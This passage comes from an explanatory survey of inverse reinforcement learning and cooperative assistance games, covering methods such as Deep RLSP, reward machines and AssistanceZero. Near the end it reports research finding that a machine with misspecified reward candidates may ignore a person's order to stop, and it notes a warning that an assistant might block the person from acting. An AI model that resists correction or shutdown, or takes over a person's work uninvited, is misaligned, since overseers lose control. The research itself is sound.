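| Vase in the robot's way | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Fragile toy train that moves by itself | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Apples to pick, with no stated task | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, task reward omits this | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
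| Vase far from Alice's usual route | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

The penalty for change made the robot break the train, because a broken train stays in one place. A basket that had been empty at the start held two apples, and RLSP learned from this to pick apples. In the battery test, the train was running and one of two batteries was gone. RLSP inferred both that Alice wants the train to run and that she dislikes batteries, since either motive would lead to nearly the same state.

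RLSP failed the last test because Alice would not have gone near that vase whether or not she cared about it, so its survival was no evidence that she did. When the robot was not given Alice's starting position, RLSP also accounted for routes that passed the vase, and the robot then avoided the vase. Shah and colleagues point out that RLSP would similarly not learn that people want oxygen in the atmosphere, because people did not put it there.

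RLSP's results also depend on T, the assumed length of the past. If T is too small, almost any goal could explain the few steps Alice took. If T is too large, RLSP still learns what to avoid but underestimates how much Alice valued her goal, because someone who picked only two apples in 100 steps would seem not to want them much.

### Simulating the past backwards

RLSP has to go through all possible states, which is feasible only in small worlds. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, replaced the full sum with samples. Their method, Deep RLSP, trains a policy on the current reward and then trains two networks to run time backwards. One guesses which action led to a given state, and the other guesses the state before that action. Each update has three steps:

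1. Simulate backwards from the observed state and add up the features of the states along the way.
2. Simulate forwards from the state where this ended, using the current policy, and add up the features again.
3. Change the reward by the difference.

If the current reward wrongly favours breaking vases, the vase breaks in the forward simulation but cannot break in the backward one, so the update lowers the reward for broken vases.

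The features come from a separate network that learns to compress states. Lindner and colleagues did not let the reward network find its own features, because one state contains too little information for that. The network could learn to assign a reward of 1 to the observed state and 0 to all others.

They took single states from policies trained on the true reward and tested Deep RLSP on simulated bodies. They compared it with GAIL, which received one full transition including the action, and with a much simpler reward that measures how similar a state's features are to those of the observed state. The table gives average returns under the true reward:

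| Task | Source policy | Deep RLSP | Similarity to the state | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pendulum | 1,000 | 303 | 6 | 1,000 |
| Cheetah runs forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 | −288 |
| Cheetah runs backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 | −335 |
| Hopper, falling ends the episode | 3,274 | 68 | 99 | 991 |
| Hopper, falling costs reward | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 | 990 |

The similarity reward beat Deep RLSP on every task except the pendulum, so simulating the past did not help with running. A state includes the speed of every joint, so a cheetah that stays in states similar to a running cheetah's is also running. The pendulum result is also weak, because it averages three runs with a standard error of 299, which is only possible if one run did well and the other two failed almost completely. For this task, Lindner and colleagues also had to add expert recordings to the data for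 the features and the backward model, because random play never balanced the pendulum.

The best evidence that simulating the past helps comes from more unusual skills. From one state of a cheetah balancing on its front leg, Deep RLSP learned to balance and hop slowly forwards, though it sometimes fell over. The similarity reward produced nothing like this. Jumping was harder to copy because it is difficult to infer the rest of a jump from one state in mid-air, and Deep RLSP needed 50 states to match it well. Lindner and colleagues judged these results by watching videos, since an attempt to measure the resemblance was inconclusive. They found the backward models hard to train and simulated at most ten steps into the past, which may explain the falls.

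### Gaps in the record

A record with gaps poses the same problem on a smaller scale, since the observer has to sum over everything that could have happened between two recorded states. A common approach, expectation-maximisation, fills each gap with sampled paths, fits a reward, and repeats. Mai, Low and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Missing Data*, avoid the sampling. For a gap that starts in state u, they solve the linear equations

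x(s) = 1(s = u) + Σ P(s | s′) x(s′), summed over s′,

where 1(s = u) is 1 in state u and 0 elsewhere, and P(s | s′) is the probability of moving from s′ to s under the current reward. If v is the next recorded state, x(v) is the probability of the gap.

Suppose a taxi is recorded at A and next recorded at D. From A, the driver goes to B with probability 0.7 and to C with probability 0.3. B always leads to D, and C leads to D half the time. The equations give x(B) = 0.7, x(C) = 0.3 and x(D) = 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85. x(v) is the expected number of visits to v, which equals the probability of reaching v only if the driver never returns to it. That assumption is reasonable for taxi trips, but not for an agent that paces up and down the corridor.

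All gaps in trips to the same destination share one set of coefficients, so the number of linear systems to solve does not grow with the number of gaps. Mai and colleagues tested the method on 1,832 taxi trips over a network of 7,288 road links, deleting a stretch from each trip. When they deleted less than 40 per cent of the links on average, the way they handled the gaps made no visible difference. At 90 per cent, the reward recovered by their method predicted the complete trips clearly better than those recovered by the other methods. Expectation-maximisation did worse than ignoring the gaps, because it considered only short paths.

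### Information that nobody recorded

A record can include every time step but omit something the demonstrator knew. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) give the example of doctors who choose treatment A for the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B for the rest. If the data omit blood pressure, a maximum-entropy observer with σ = 1 will infer that B's reward is log 3 ≈ 1.10 higher than A's for every patient, and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes.

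Benac and colleagues instead assume that the doctors were right and measure how much unrecorded information would be needed to explain their decisions. They first fit an ordinary reward r(x, a) to the recorded observations x. They then freeze it and give each patient n a set of adjustments zₙ, which raise or lower the reward of particular actions in particular regions of the data. Finally, they find the smallest total adjustment, Σ |zₙ|, that makes the recorded actions look nearly optimal.

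In a simulated navigation task where one hidden bit decided whether to turn left or right, the average adjustment was 1.2. It was 1.1 when one hidden bit controlled two turns, and 2.7 when two separate bits did. The results for low blood pressure treatment in real intensive-care records were:

| Recorded information | Actions matched before adjustment | Actions matched after | Average adjustment |
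|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.7 |
| Time and weakly predictive measurements | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.6 |
| All recorded measurements | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.6 |

Adding useful measurements more than halved the adjustment, while adding irrelevant ones barely changed it. The method chooses each patient's adjustments after seeing that patient's treatments, so the higher match rates are not evidence of better prediction. The remaining 5.6 could come from missing information or from real mistakes by the clinicians. The data are not enough to separate these causes, just as behaviour alone is not enough to separate a reward from irrationality.

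### A demonstrator who is still learning

A person who is new to a task starts badly and improves, and an observer can use this pattern in their mistakes. Ordinary IRL instead assumes a fixed level of skill. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from the learner's actions under two models of learning.

A "no-regret" learner may learn in any way, as long as its average loss per step compared with the best policy shrinks to zero. An observer of such a learner can generally recover only the best action in each state. The proof uses a learner that always takes action 1. This learner has no regret both when action 1 earns 1 and the others earn nothing, and when all actions earn the same, so no method can come close to the true rewards in both cases. Predicting that the learner's latest action is the best one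 does nearly as well as the learner itself, losing at most 1 more in total in a task with a single state and rewards between 0 and 1.

The other model is a Boltzmann learner, whose estimate of the reward converges to the truth but whose choices stay noisy. The observer can then ignore the learning and treat the whole record as if it came from one fixed policy. If p(a) is the share of the record in which the learner took action a, the estimate is

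r(a) = σ [log p(a) − average of log p over all actions].

Suppose two actions earn 0 and 2, and σ = 1. The learner chooses at random for 100 steps and then takes the better action with probability 0.88. After 1,000 steps, the expected shares give a difference in reward of 1.68, and after 10,000 steps they give 1.96. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the error after t steps is, with high probability, at most about

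(1/κ) [2σ √(2 log(2|A|T/δ)/t) + f(t)/t],

where κ is the smallest probability of any action, |A| the number of actions, T the length of the whole record, δ the chance that the bound fails, and f(t) a limit on the learner's own accumulated error. The first term comes from the randomness of the choices and the second from the early mistakes. The bound is poor if the learner rarely takes some action, because κ is then small.

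The observer has to know σ, as with any noisy agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their noisy learner is not a realistic model of human limitations, since it must eventually estimate the reward perfectly.

### Several poor demonstrators

Even if nobody is good at the whole task, different people may be good at different parts of it. Suppose a task consists of three separate choices, each with a right and a wrong option, and each of three demonstrators gets a different one right and the other two wrong. In the pooled record, they get each choice right only a third of the time. A maximum-entropy observer with σ = 1 would conclude that the wrong option is better by log 2 ≈ 0.69 in all three cases.

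Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do not pool the records. They require an upper limit εₖ on how far each demonstrator k falls short of the best possible return, and keep only the rewards that satisfy

best possible return − return of demonstrator k ≤ εₖ

for every k. This extends the feasible reward set to demonstrators who are not optimal. Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set, and the true reward stays in it if the limits are correct.

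The set still contains useless rewards, such as a constant one, so Kim and colleagues choose the reward that gives the demonstrators the largest advantage over a baseline policy known to be worse. In the example, if each right choice is worth 1 more than the wrong one, each demonstrator loses 2. With ε = 2 and a baseline that gets everything wrong, the method recovers the difference of 1 for all three choices. With a baseline that chooses at random, it would assign higher rewards to the wrong options, because that baseline gets half the choices right on average, more than any of the demonstrators.

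Kim and colleagues prove that the method can recover a reward under which the truly best policy is almost optimal, even if no demonstrator comes close to that policy, as long as the demonstrators together rule out every reward under which that policy would be far from optimal. They tested the method on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one, and measured how far the truly best policy fell short of optimal under the learned reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043 with their method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with maximum-entropy IRL.

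In another test, Kim and colleagues trained a small language model to score solutions to arithmetic problems, using demonstrators who each knew one of five tools. With demonstrators for all five tools, the model scored the best solution higher than one with at most one error 75 per cent of the time. The maximum-entropy version averaged 32 per cent, which is worse than guessing. The method's main weakness is that someone has to supply the limits. A limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward, and one that is too loose excludes very little. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits when the right ones are unknown, then tightening them while checking performance.

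### Tasks that need memory

A skilled demonstrator can also look incompetent if the task has stages. Suppose an agent must repeatedly collect a parcel in cell 0 of the corridor and deliver it to cell 4. In cell 2, the agent goes left when it has no parcel and right when it has one, so an observer who records only the cell sees it go each way half the time, like the coin-tosser. No reward that depends only on the cell explains this behaviour.

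A reward machine adds the missing memory. It is a small automaton with one node for each stage of the task. Each state of the environment has a label, such as "pickup" or "drop-off", which determines the next node and how much reward the agent receives. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) shows how to infer such a machine when the observer knows the labels but sees neither the rewards nor the nodes. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) shows how to infer the labels as well.

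Both methods compare what the agent does in the same state after different histories. If the agent in cell 2 usually goes right after visiting cell 0 but left after visiting cell 4, the two histories must have led to different nodes. The program collects all such pairs of histories and passes them to a logic solver, which searches for labels and a machine that lead the two histories in each pair to different nodes. A separate IRL step then finds the rewards, treating each combination of state and node as a single state.

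Shehab and colleagues prove that the following data suffice to find the labels and the machine's structure:

- the dynamics of the environment, with a finite number of states |S|;
- an upper limit u on the number of nodes;
- the agent's action probabilities after every possible history of up to |S|u² states.

The proof runs the true machine and a candidate side by side. There are at most |S|u² combinations of environment state and the two machines' nodes, so any longer history must repeat one. Removing the steps between the two occurrences leaves both machines in the same final nodes. So if a long pair of histories could reveal an error in the candidate, a shorter pair would too. For the corridor with a two-node machine, histories of at most 20 states are enough. Even with these data, the observer cannot distinguish machines that lead to the same behaviour after every history in that environment.

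In practice, much shorter histories can be enough. On a 4 × 4 grid where a robot patrolled four rooms in order, the limit is 256 states, but histories of 9 states left only the correct machine and copies of it with different names for the nodes and labels. Even at that length, the method needed 382,000 histories and 414 million pairs. To reduce these numbers, the 2026 method has an active version that starts from short histories and then queries the pairs that split the remaining candidates most evenly. With its better setting, the active version found the correct machine in 29 of 30 trials, using 292,000 pairs and about half the computing time.

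The method needs the agent's action probabilities, so trajectories of states alone are not enough, despite the paper's title. An observer would have to estimate these probabilities from recorded actions, which requires seeing the agent follow each history many times. The number of histories grows exponentially with their length. The active version also needs an agent that can answer questions about histories the observer chooses, which a finished recording cannot provide.

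## Cooperative games in which a person and a machine share an unknown reward

In an assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the person shares a reward with the machine and so has a reason to make their wishes clear. The taxi drivers, the doctors and the agent in the corridor had no such reason, because they gained nothing from being understood.

### The rules of the game

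Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined the game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It consists of:

- a set of states S;
- a set of actions for the person, Aᴴ, and another for the machine, Aᴿ;
- dynamics T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), which depend on both players' actions;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, and a reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ);
- a probability distribution P₀(s₀, θ) over the starting state and the parameter;
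- a discount factor γ.

The game begins with a random draw of the initial state s₀ and the reward parameter θ, and only the person learns θ. At every step, both players see the state, choose their actions, and then see each other's action. Both receive the same reward, but the machine never sees it. The machine's policy can depend only on the states and actions so far. This is the same kind of data that an ordinary IRL method with recorded actions uses, except that the machine's own actions affect what is recorded.

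The machine maximises the person's reward without adopting it as its own. A robot that watches someone in the morning and infers that they want coffee should fetch it for them, not try to drink it itself.

After each of the person's actions, the machine updates its belief b, which gives a probability to every θ, by Bayes' rule:

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) πᴴ(aᴴ | s, b, θ).

This update requires the machine to know how the person would act for every θ, and the person's best action depends on how the machine will respond. In general, planning for two players with separate information takes time that grows doubly exponentially. Assistance games are easier because θ is the only private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replace the two players with a single coordinator who sees everything except θ. At each step, the coordinator chooses an action for the machine and a rule for the person, such as "make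 bread if you want a sandwich and chop tomatoes if you want soup". The person applies the rule to the real θ, and the coordinator learns from the resulting action.

The coordinator's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision process in which a single agent cannot see the whole state. It has only |S| × |Θ| hidden states, so some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the machine's belief.

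The number of rules is still a problem. A rule assigns an action to every θ, so there are |Aᴴ| to the power |Θ| of them. With two recipes and four actions for each player (add bread, meat or tomatoes, or do nothing), the coordinator has 4² × 4 = 64 options per step. With ten recipes it has over four million. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes the rules from the search. A plan for the machine already specifies how it would respond to each of the person's actions, so the program can calculate the person's best action for each θ directly. That leaves four options per step however many recipes there are. The same calculation works for a person who chooses noisily based on their Q-values. For exact planning, Malik and colleagues measured a speed-up of several orders of magnitude.

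The optimal pair of policies is the best the person and the machine could do if they agreed on everything before the person learned θ. Real people have made no such agreement with their machines. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this and leave how the players coordinate to later work.

### Paperclips and staples

The main example has two rounds. The person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The machine then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the machine starts with a uniform prior over θ between 0 and 1. There is no discounting.

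The reward is linear in θ, so the machine does best by acting on the average θ under its belief. It makes 90 paperclips if that average is above 5/9, 90 staples if it is below 4/9, and 50 of each in between.

A person working alone would make two paperclips if θ is above ½ and two staples if it is below. They would have a reason to make one of each only at exactly ½, where all three choices are worth 1. Suppose the machine expects this behaviour, as an ordinary IRL method would. Two staples then tell it that θ is somewhere between 0 and ½, with an average of ¼, so it makes 90 staples. The person's options are:

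| Person makes | Reward in the first round | Machine then makes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paperclips | 2θ | 90 paperclips | 92θ |
| 1 of each | 1 | 50 of each | 51 |
| 2 staples | 2(1 − θ) | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |

Making one of each is best when 51 is at least 92θ and at least 92(1 − θ), so θ must be between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 and 0.554. If θ = 0.49, the lone expert's choice of two staples earns 1.02 in the first round and 45.90 in the second. Making one of each earns 0.02 less in the first round but raises the second-round reward to 50.

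The machine can work out that the person will do this. One of each now suggests that θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, with an average of ½, and two staples suggest that θ is below 41/92. The machine's best responses stay the same, so neither player has a reason to change strategy.

The example proves that acting as an expert is not always the best way to teach a machine, even one that expects the person to act as an expert. But here teaching raises the total only slightly, from 69 to about 69.27 when averaged over all values of θ, because it changes the person's choice for just 11 per cent of those values.

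Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a clearer difference in a simulated navigation task. A simulated person steered a robot around a grid for half of the available time. The program then put the robot in a random place and let it act on the reward it had inferred by maximum-entropy IRL. The reward was a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, each strongest at a known point on the map. The expert demonstrator maximised reward during the demonstration. The instructive one chose the trajectory τ that maximised

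φ(τ) · θ − η ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²,

where φ(τ) is the trajectory's feature totals, φ_θ is the totals the robot would expect from someone with the true θ, and η sets how much the demonstrator cares about teaching. In one example with two areas of high reward, the expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. The instructive demonstrator visited both.

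The experiment tested both demonstrators on the same 500 random rewards. The instructive one did better on all three measures: the robot's regret, the distance between the learned and true reward weights, and the difference between the behaviours predicted from the two rewards. The F statistic, which compares an effect with the noise, was above 962 on each measure, too high for chance to explain. It does not measure how much reward the teaching was worth. In a follow-up, regret was lowest when the robot expected a moderately noisy demonstrator. As in ordinary IRL, a robot that expects either random or perfect behaviour can tell fewer rewards apart. In all of these tests, the "person" was a program that knew how the robot learned.

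### Learning from a partner's responses

A machine can also get informative behaviour from a person who makes no effort to teach, by changing the situation in which they act. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) studies a game played in episodes. In each episode, the machine announces its policy π¹, the person responds with the policy π² that is best for the shared reward, and the two act together until the episode ends. The machine knows the dynamics but never observes a reward. It observes the person's whole policy or, in a harder version, only one trajectory of states and actions.

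Once the machine has committed itself, the person faces an ordinary single-agent problem with the dynamics

P(s′ | s, b) = Σ π¹(a | s) T(s′ | s, a, b), summed over the machine's actions a,

where b is the person's action. The response therefore gives one set of Ng and Russell's inequalities for these dynamics, and the reward must satisfy the inequalities from every episode so far.

In the corridor, the walk to cell 4 left the reward x of cell 3 anywhere between −9 and 1, even when the observer knew the rewards of the other cells. Suppose the machine controls a door between cells 3 and 4 and commits to unlocking it with probability p at each step. For a person in cell 2, entering cell 3 and pushing right until the door opens is worth

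V = x + 0.9 [10p + (1 − p)V], so V = (x + 9p)/(0.1 + 0.9p).

Staying out is worth 0, so the person enters only if x is above −9p. This threshold is −9 when p = 1, as before, −4.5 when p = ½, and 0 when the door is locked. By varying p from one episode to the next, the machine can measure any negative x to any desired precision.

If the machine could only switch a light on and off, the person would face the same dynamics in every episode, so every episode would give the same inequalities. Even with the door, if x lies between 0 and 1, the person goes through whenever it opens, whatever p is, so their behaviour does not narrow the range further. To narrow it, the machine would need another kind of influence, such as a step from cell 3 that may lead either to cell 4 or back to cell 0.

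Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that a machine able to create any dynamics has a policy for which the person's best response is consistent only with the true reward, up to positive scaling and an added constant. With more than two states, such an environment must make the person exactly indifferent between some choices, because strict preferences would stay the same if the reward changed slightly. The machine cannot design these choices without starting from the correct reward as a guess. The theorem therefore gives it a way to check a guess in one episode, but not to find an unknown reward that quickly.

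Their algorithm needs less control over the environment. In each episode it picks a reward that satisfies all the inequalities so far, plans the best joint policy for that reward, and commits to the machine's half. Its average regret falls to zero if every reward that would lead to a bad joint policy would also make the person's response look suboptimal. This condition can fail because the machine may settle into unhelpful behaviour to which the person's best response is the same under the true reward and the wrong one.

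In one test, the machine unlocked two of the four doors around a cart in a 7 × 7 maze, and a simulated partner, given the positions of three rewards, moved the cart. After a few episodes, the machine's regret was well below that of a standard IRL method that used the partner's response to only one policy. With noisy partners and recorded trajectories, data from new mazes improved the learned reward more than additional data from the same maze. These results are averages over five and ten runs.

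Noisy partners make both learning and planning harder. One commitment is best from every starting state when the partner is optimal, but there may be no such commitment when the partner is Boltzmann-rational. Planning then requires information about where episodes are likely to start.

### Watching a team from outside

A third party who watches two people cooperate has less information than either of them. Lin, Adams and Beling (2018), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games*, assume that the observer knows both players' policies and the dynamics. If the players maximise their combined reward, the inequalities that constrain the rewards contain only the sum r₁ + r₂, so moving reward from one player to the other leaves the behaviour unchanged.

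Suppose two hunters each receive 2 if they hunt a stag together. A hunter who goes after a hare receives 1, and one who hunts the stag alone receives nothing. If they maximise their total reward, their joint stag hunt is equally consistent with one hunter receiving all 4. If each hunter instead cares only about their own reward and both prefer the joint hunt to every other outcome, that division is impossible, because the hunter who received nothing would rather have a hare. The actions don't reveal which assumption is right, and Lin and colleagues require the observer to know it beforehand. They then use a prior for each player to choose among the remaining rewards. An assistance game avoids the problem by assuming that both players have the same reward.

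### A building assistant with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals

For years, researchers solved assistance games only with small sets of possible rewards, usually about ten. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game modeled on the video game Minecraft, in which a person wants to build a particular house and the assistant does not know which one. The grid has 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten block types (including air), and there are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A correct change to a block earns a reward of 1, and an incorrect change earns −1.

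The assistant was trained with a fixed model of the person, so finding its best response meant solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, failed to find a good response. Most blocks that the assistant places early in training are wrong and reduce the reward, so it learns to build almost nothing.

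AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from acting on that prediction. It extends AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by using a neural network to guide a search through possible moves. Such a search requires the reward and the next state for each move, but here both depend on the unknown goal. The network therefore has four outputs: an action for the assistant, an estimate of future reward, a probability for each block type at each position in the finished house, and a prediction of the person's next action. The search uses the last two to simulate what would follow each move.

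During training in simulation, the program does use the true goals and rewards to correct the network. The finished assistant receives only the states and the two players' actions. The table shows how it did on houses that were not in the training data:

| Model of the person | Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | none | 70.8% | 200 | – |
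| Imitation | standard PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Imitation | best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Imitation | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| Imitation with planning | none | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitation with planning | copies a human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Imitation with planning | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The best version of PPO received reward only for its own actions, which reduced the noise but meant the two players no longer shared a reward. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant might learn to stop the person from acting so that it can do the work itself.

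The quality of the assistant is limited by the model of the person it trains with. Models that maximised reward finished at least 99 per cent of the house in ten minutes, whereas real people finished 80 per cent, and they predicted individual actions badly. A model that imitated recordings of five people predicted actions well, but its small errors accumulated and it finished only 41 per cent. Adding planning to the imitation raised this to 75 per cent with little loss of accuracy, and the final assistant trained with this version.

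They then tested the assistant with real people, each of whom built the same house under several conditions. On a scale of 1 to 5, participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that copied human assistants and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. After someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed the others. This is good evidence that a large assistance game can produce a useful assistant, although only for a task where success is measured by counting correct blocks. In both the recordings and the tests, people also built from a visible blueprint, so they knew exactly what they wanted.

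### How close to optimal an efficient method can get

AssistanceZero is not guaranteed to come close to the best possible pair of policies. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, provide such a guarantee for a simpler, repeated version of the game. In each round, the person sees a preference θ, which may change between rounds, and acts. The assistant sees the action, responds, and then sees the reward that both receive. The assistant therefore has more information than in the original game, where rewards stay hidden.

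With efficient algorithms, the two players can earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, minus a loss that becomes negligible per round as the game goes on. Over T rounds, the total loss grows roughly as T^(3/4), or as √T if the players agree on a code beforehand. A proof also shows that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage unless every problem in the class NP has an efficient randomised solution, which few computer scientists expect.

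The proof uses games in which the person's actions serve only as signals. Suppose a person has one of six equally common wishes and can press one of two buttons. The assistant can bring box A, which satisfies wishes 1, 2 and 3, box B, which satisfies 4, 5 and 6, or box C, which satisfies 2, 3, 4 and 5. With two buttons, the assistant can use at most two boxes, so planning the game means finding the pair that satisfies the most wishes. A and B satisfy all six, but a program that starts with the largest box, C, can satisfy only five. Choosing the boxes is a maximum coverage problem, and Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than a fraction 1 − 1/e of the best coverage is NP-hard.

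The same structure makes 63 per cent achievable. Each additional pairing of a signal with a response helps less the more pairings there already are, and efficient methods for problems with such diminishing returns reach this share. To coordinate, the person plans for both players and rarely changes the plan, while the assistant learns from the rewards and adapts after each change.

The limit applies to the hardest games, so an efficient method may do much better in a particular one. The guarantee holds only if the person follows the prescribed algorithm and the sequence of preferences does not depend on how the players act. If an adversary could choose each preference after studying the players' earlier play, then with three preferences and two signals the players would lose at least T/6 compared with the best fixed pair, however they learned.

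### Solving the game in one round of reasoning

Some assistance games have an exact solution that is easy to compute. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give an example in which a person and a robot build one of two shapes from four blocks, two of which are already stacked. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The person places the third block and the robot places the fourth. Each block earns 1 if placed correctly and −1 if not.

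A "literal" robot assumes that the person builds as if alone. Someone who wants the wide shape always places the block at the side, while someone who wants the tall shape is equally happy with either place. If b is the prior probability of the wide shape, then after a block at the side it becomes

b / [b + (1 − b)/2] = 2b/(1 + b).

For b = 0.2 this is only ⅓, so the robot puts the last block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person puts the third block on top instead, the robot assigns probability 1 to their wanting the tall shape and also completes it. A person who wants the wide shape cannot get it when b is below ⅓.

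A "pedagogic" person considers how the literal robot will respond. Suppose that robot is slightly noisy, with σ = 1. If the person wants the tall shape, placing a block on top makes the goal clear and earns an average reward of 1.76, while placing it at the side leaves the goal ambiguous and earns 1.32. People who want the tall shape therefore choose the top, and only those who want the wide shape choose the side. A "pragmatic" robot accounts for this and infers from a block at the side that the person wants the wide shape, whatever the prior.

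Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies for the whole game if the best signals for different goals do not overlap and sending a signal does not lower the reward. The blocks example meets both conditions, since someone who wants the tall shape gives up no reward by starting with the top. In the paperclip game, signalling lowers the reward, and three possible opening moves cannot identify a θ that could be any number from 0 to 1. When the conditions hold, computing time grows only with the number of goals times the number of actions available to each player.

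The theorem assumes a perfectly rational person, who acts on any advantage, however small. In the block game, the advantage of signalling can shrink exponentially as the imagined literal robot becomes less noisy, because that robot will then build the tall shape almost regardless of the signal. A real person might not notice such a small advantage. The tests were calculations for the block example and involved no human participants.

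### When people do not teach

The pragmatic robot makes a mistake if the person is not teaching. Half of the people who want the tall shape and build as if alone will put their block at the side, and the robot will then build the wide one. With b = 0.2 and no noise, the average scores are:

| | Person builds as if alone | Person teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Pragmatic robot | 1.2 | 2.0 |

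Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that this ranking holds in every game with a shared reward. The pragmatic robot is the best response to a teacher, so with a teacher it does at least as well as the literal robot. The literal robot, by the definition of teaching, does at least as well with a teacher as with a person who acts as if alone. The literal robot is also the best response to a person who acts as if alone, so with such a person it does at least as well as the pragmatic robot. Treating a non-teacher as a teacher is therefore never better, and usually worse, than the opposite mistake.

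This was tested on recordings of 60 people from an earlier study by Ho and colleagues. Each participant crossed a grid of coloured tiles to reach a goal worth 10 points. There were three colours, and each was either safe or took away 2 points per step. Some participants earned only their own points, while others also earned a bonus based on how well another person did after learning from their path. The machine was given the states and actions and had to infer which of eight reward functions was the true one.

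As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic machine with non-teachers did significantly worse than the literal machine with teachers. But although the pragmatic machine was clearly better than the literal one with simulated teachers, it was no better with real people who were trying to teach. One reason is that people vary, and the teaching model described only 70.0 per cent of these people better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pragmatic machine's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90 per cent, which would still have left it ahead of the literal one. People must therefore also differ from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

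A more accurate model of people may not help a machine infer the reward. In a small example, Milli and Dragan compare two models on nine observed actions. The first makes the actions four times as probable as the second does, but it gives the correct goals a joint probability of 0.125, compared with 0.148 for the second. The first model is more accurate on actions that already identify the goal and less accurate on ambiguous ones. With the recorded data too, giving the pragmatic machine a model that predicted people much better did not improve its guesses about the reward.

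Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that, however people behave, a pragmatic robot responds more strongly to their actions, which gives them more control. This is true in the block game, where a person can get either shape from the pragmatic robot but only the tall one from the literal robot, provided the person knows what the signals mean. The reply is therefore most convincing for people who use a machine often enough to learn how it responds, whereas the participants in Ho's study received no feedback from a machine. AssistanceZero takes a third approach. It learns from recordings how people behave with and without an assistant, and its success with real users shows that a machine can be helpful without assuming that people are ideal teachers.

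Mistakes about which options a person had can mislead an assistant, just as they mislead ordinary IRL. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys peanuts in an expensive, flashy package because they could not properly assess the cheaper one. A robot that assumes they compared both will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. In the worst case, the person's choice is the worst for their true reward among the options the robot assumes they had, so the robot becomes more confident in the opposite reward.

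### When the true reward is not among the candidates

Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by a likelihood, so a reward with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the person does. In the paperclip game, more items are better under every θ, and 50 of each is worth 50 whatever θ is. If the person's shelves are full and they want the machine to make nothing, no θ represents that preference, and the machine will become confident about the exchange rate between two things the person does not want.

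*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assumes that the machine knows the correct form of the reward function and lacks only the value of θ. This assumption matters most when the person gives an order. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) drops it to examine whether such machines still accept correction. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) proves that, in its model, a machine will disobey even the person's first order if no candidate reward makes that order optimal. The paperclip machine would therefore ignore an instruction to stop.

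One safeguard is for the machine to detect when none of its candidates explains the person's behaviour. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac expect a robot to lose confidence and typically do nothing when it observes an action that is improbable under every goal. This would help with the order to stop, which makes no sense for any θ, but not if the person with full shelves made one paperclip and one staple in the first round, because that is ordinary behaviour for someone with a θ near ½.

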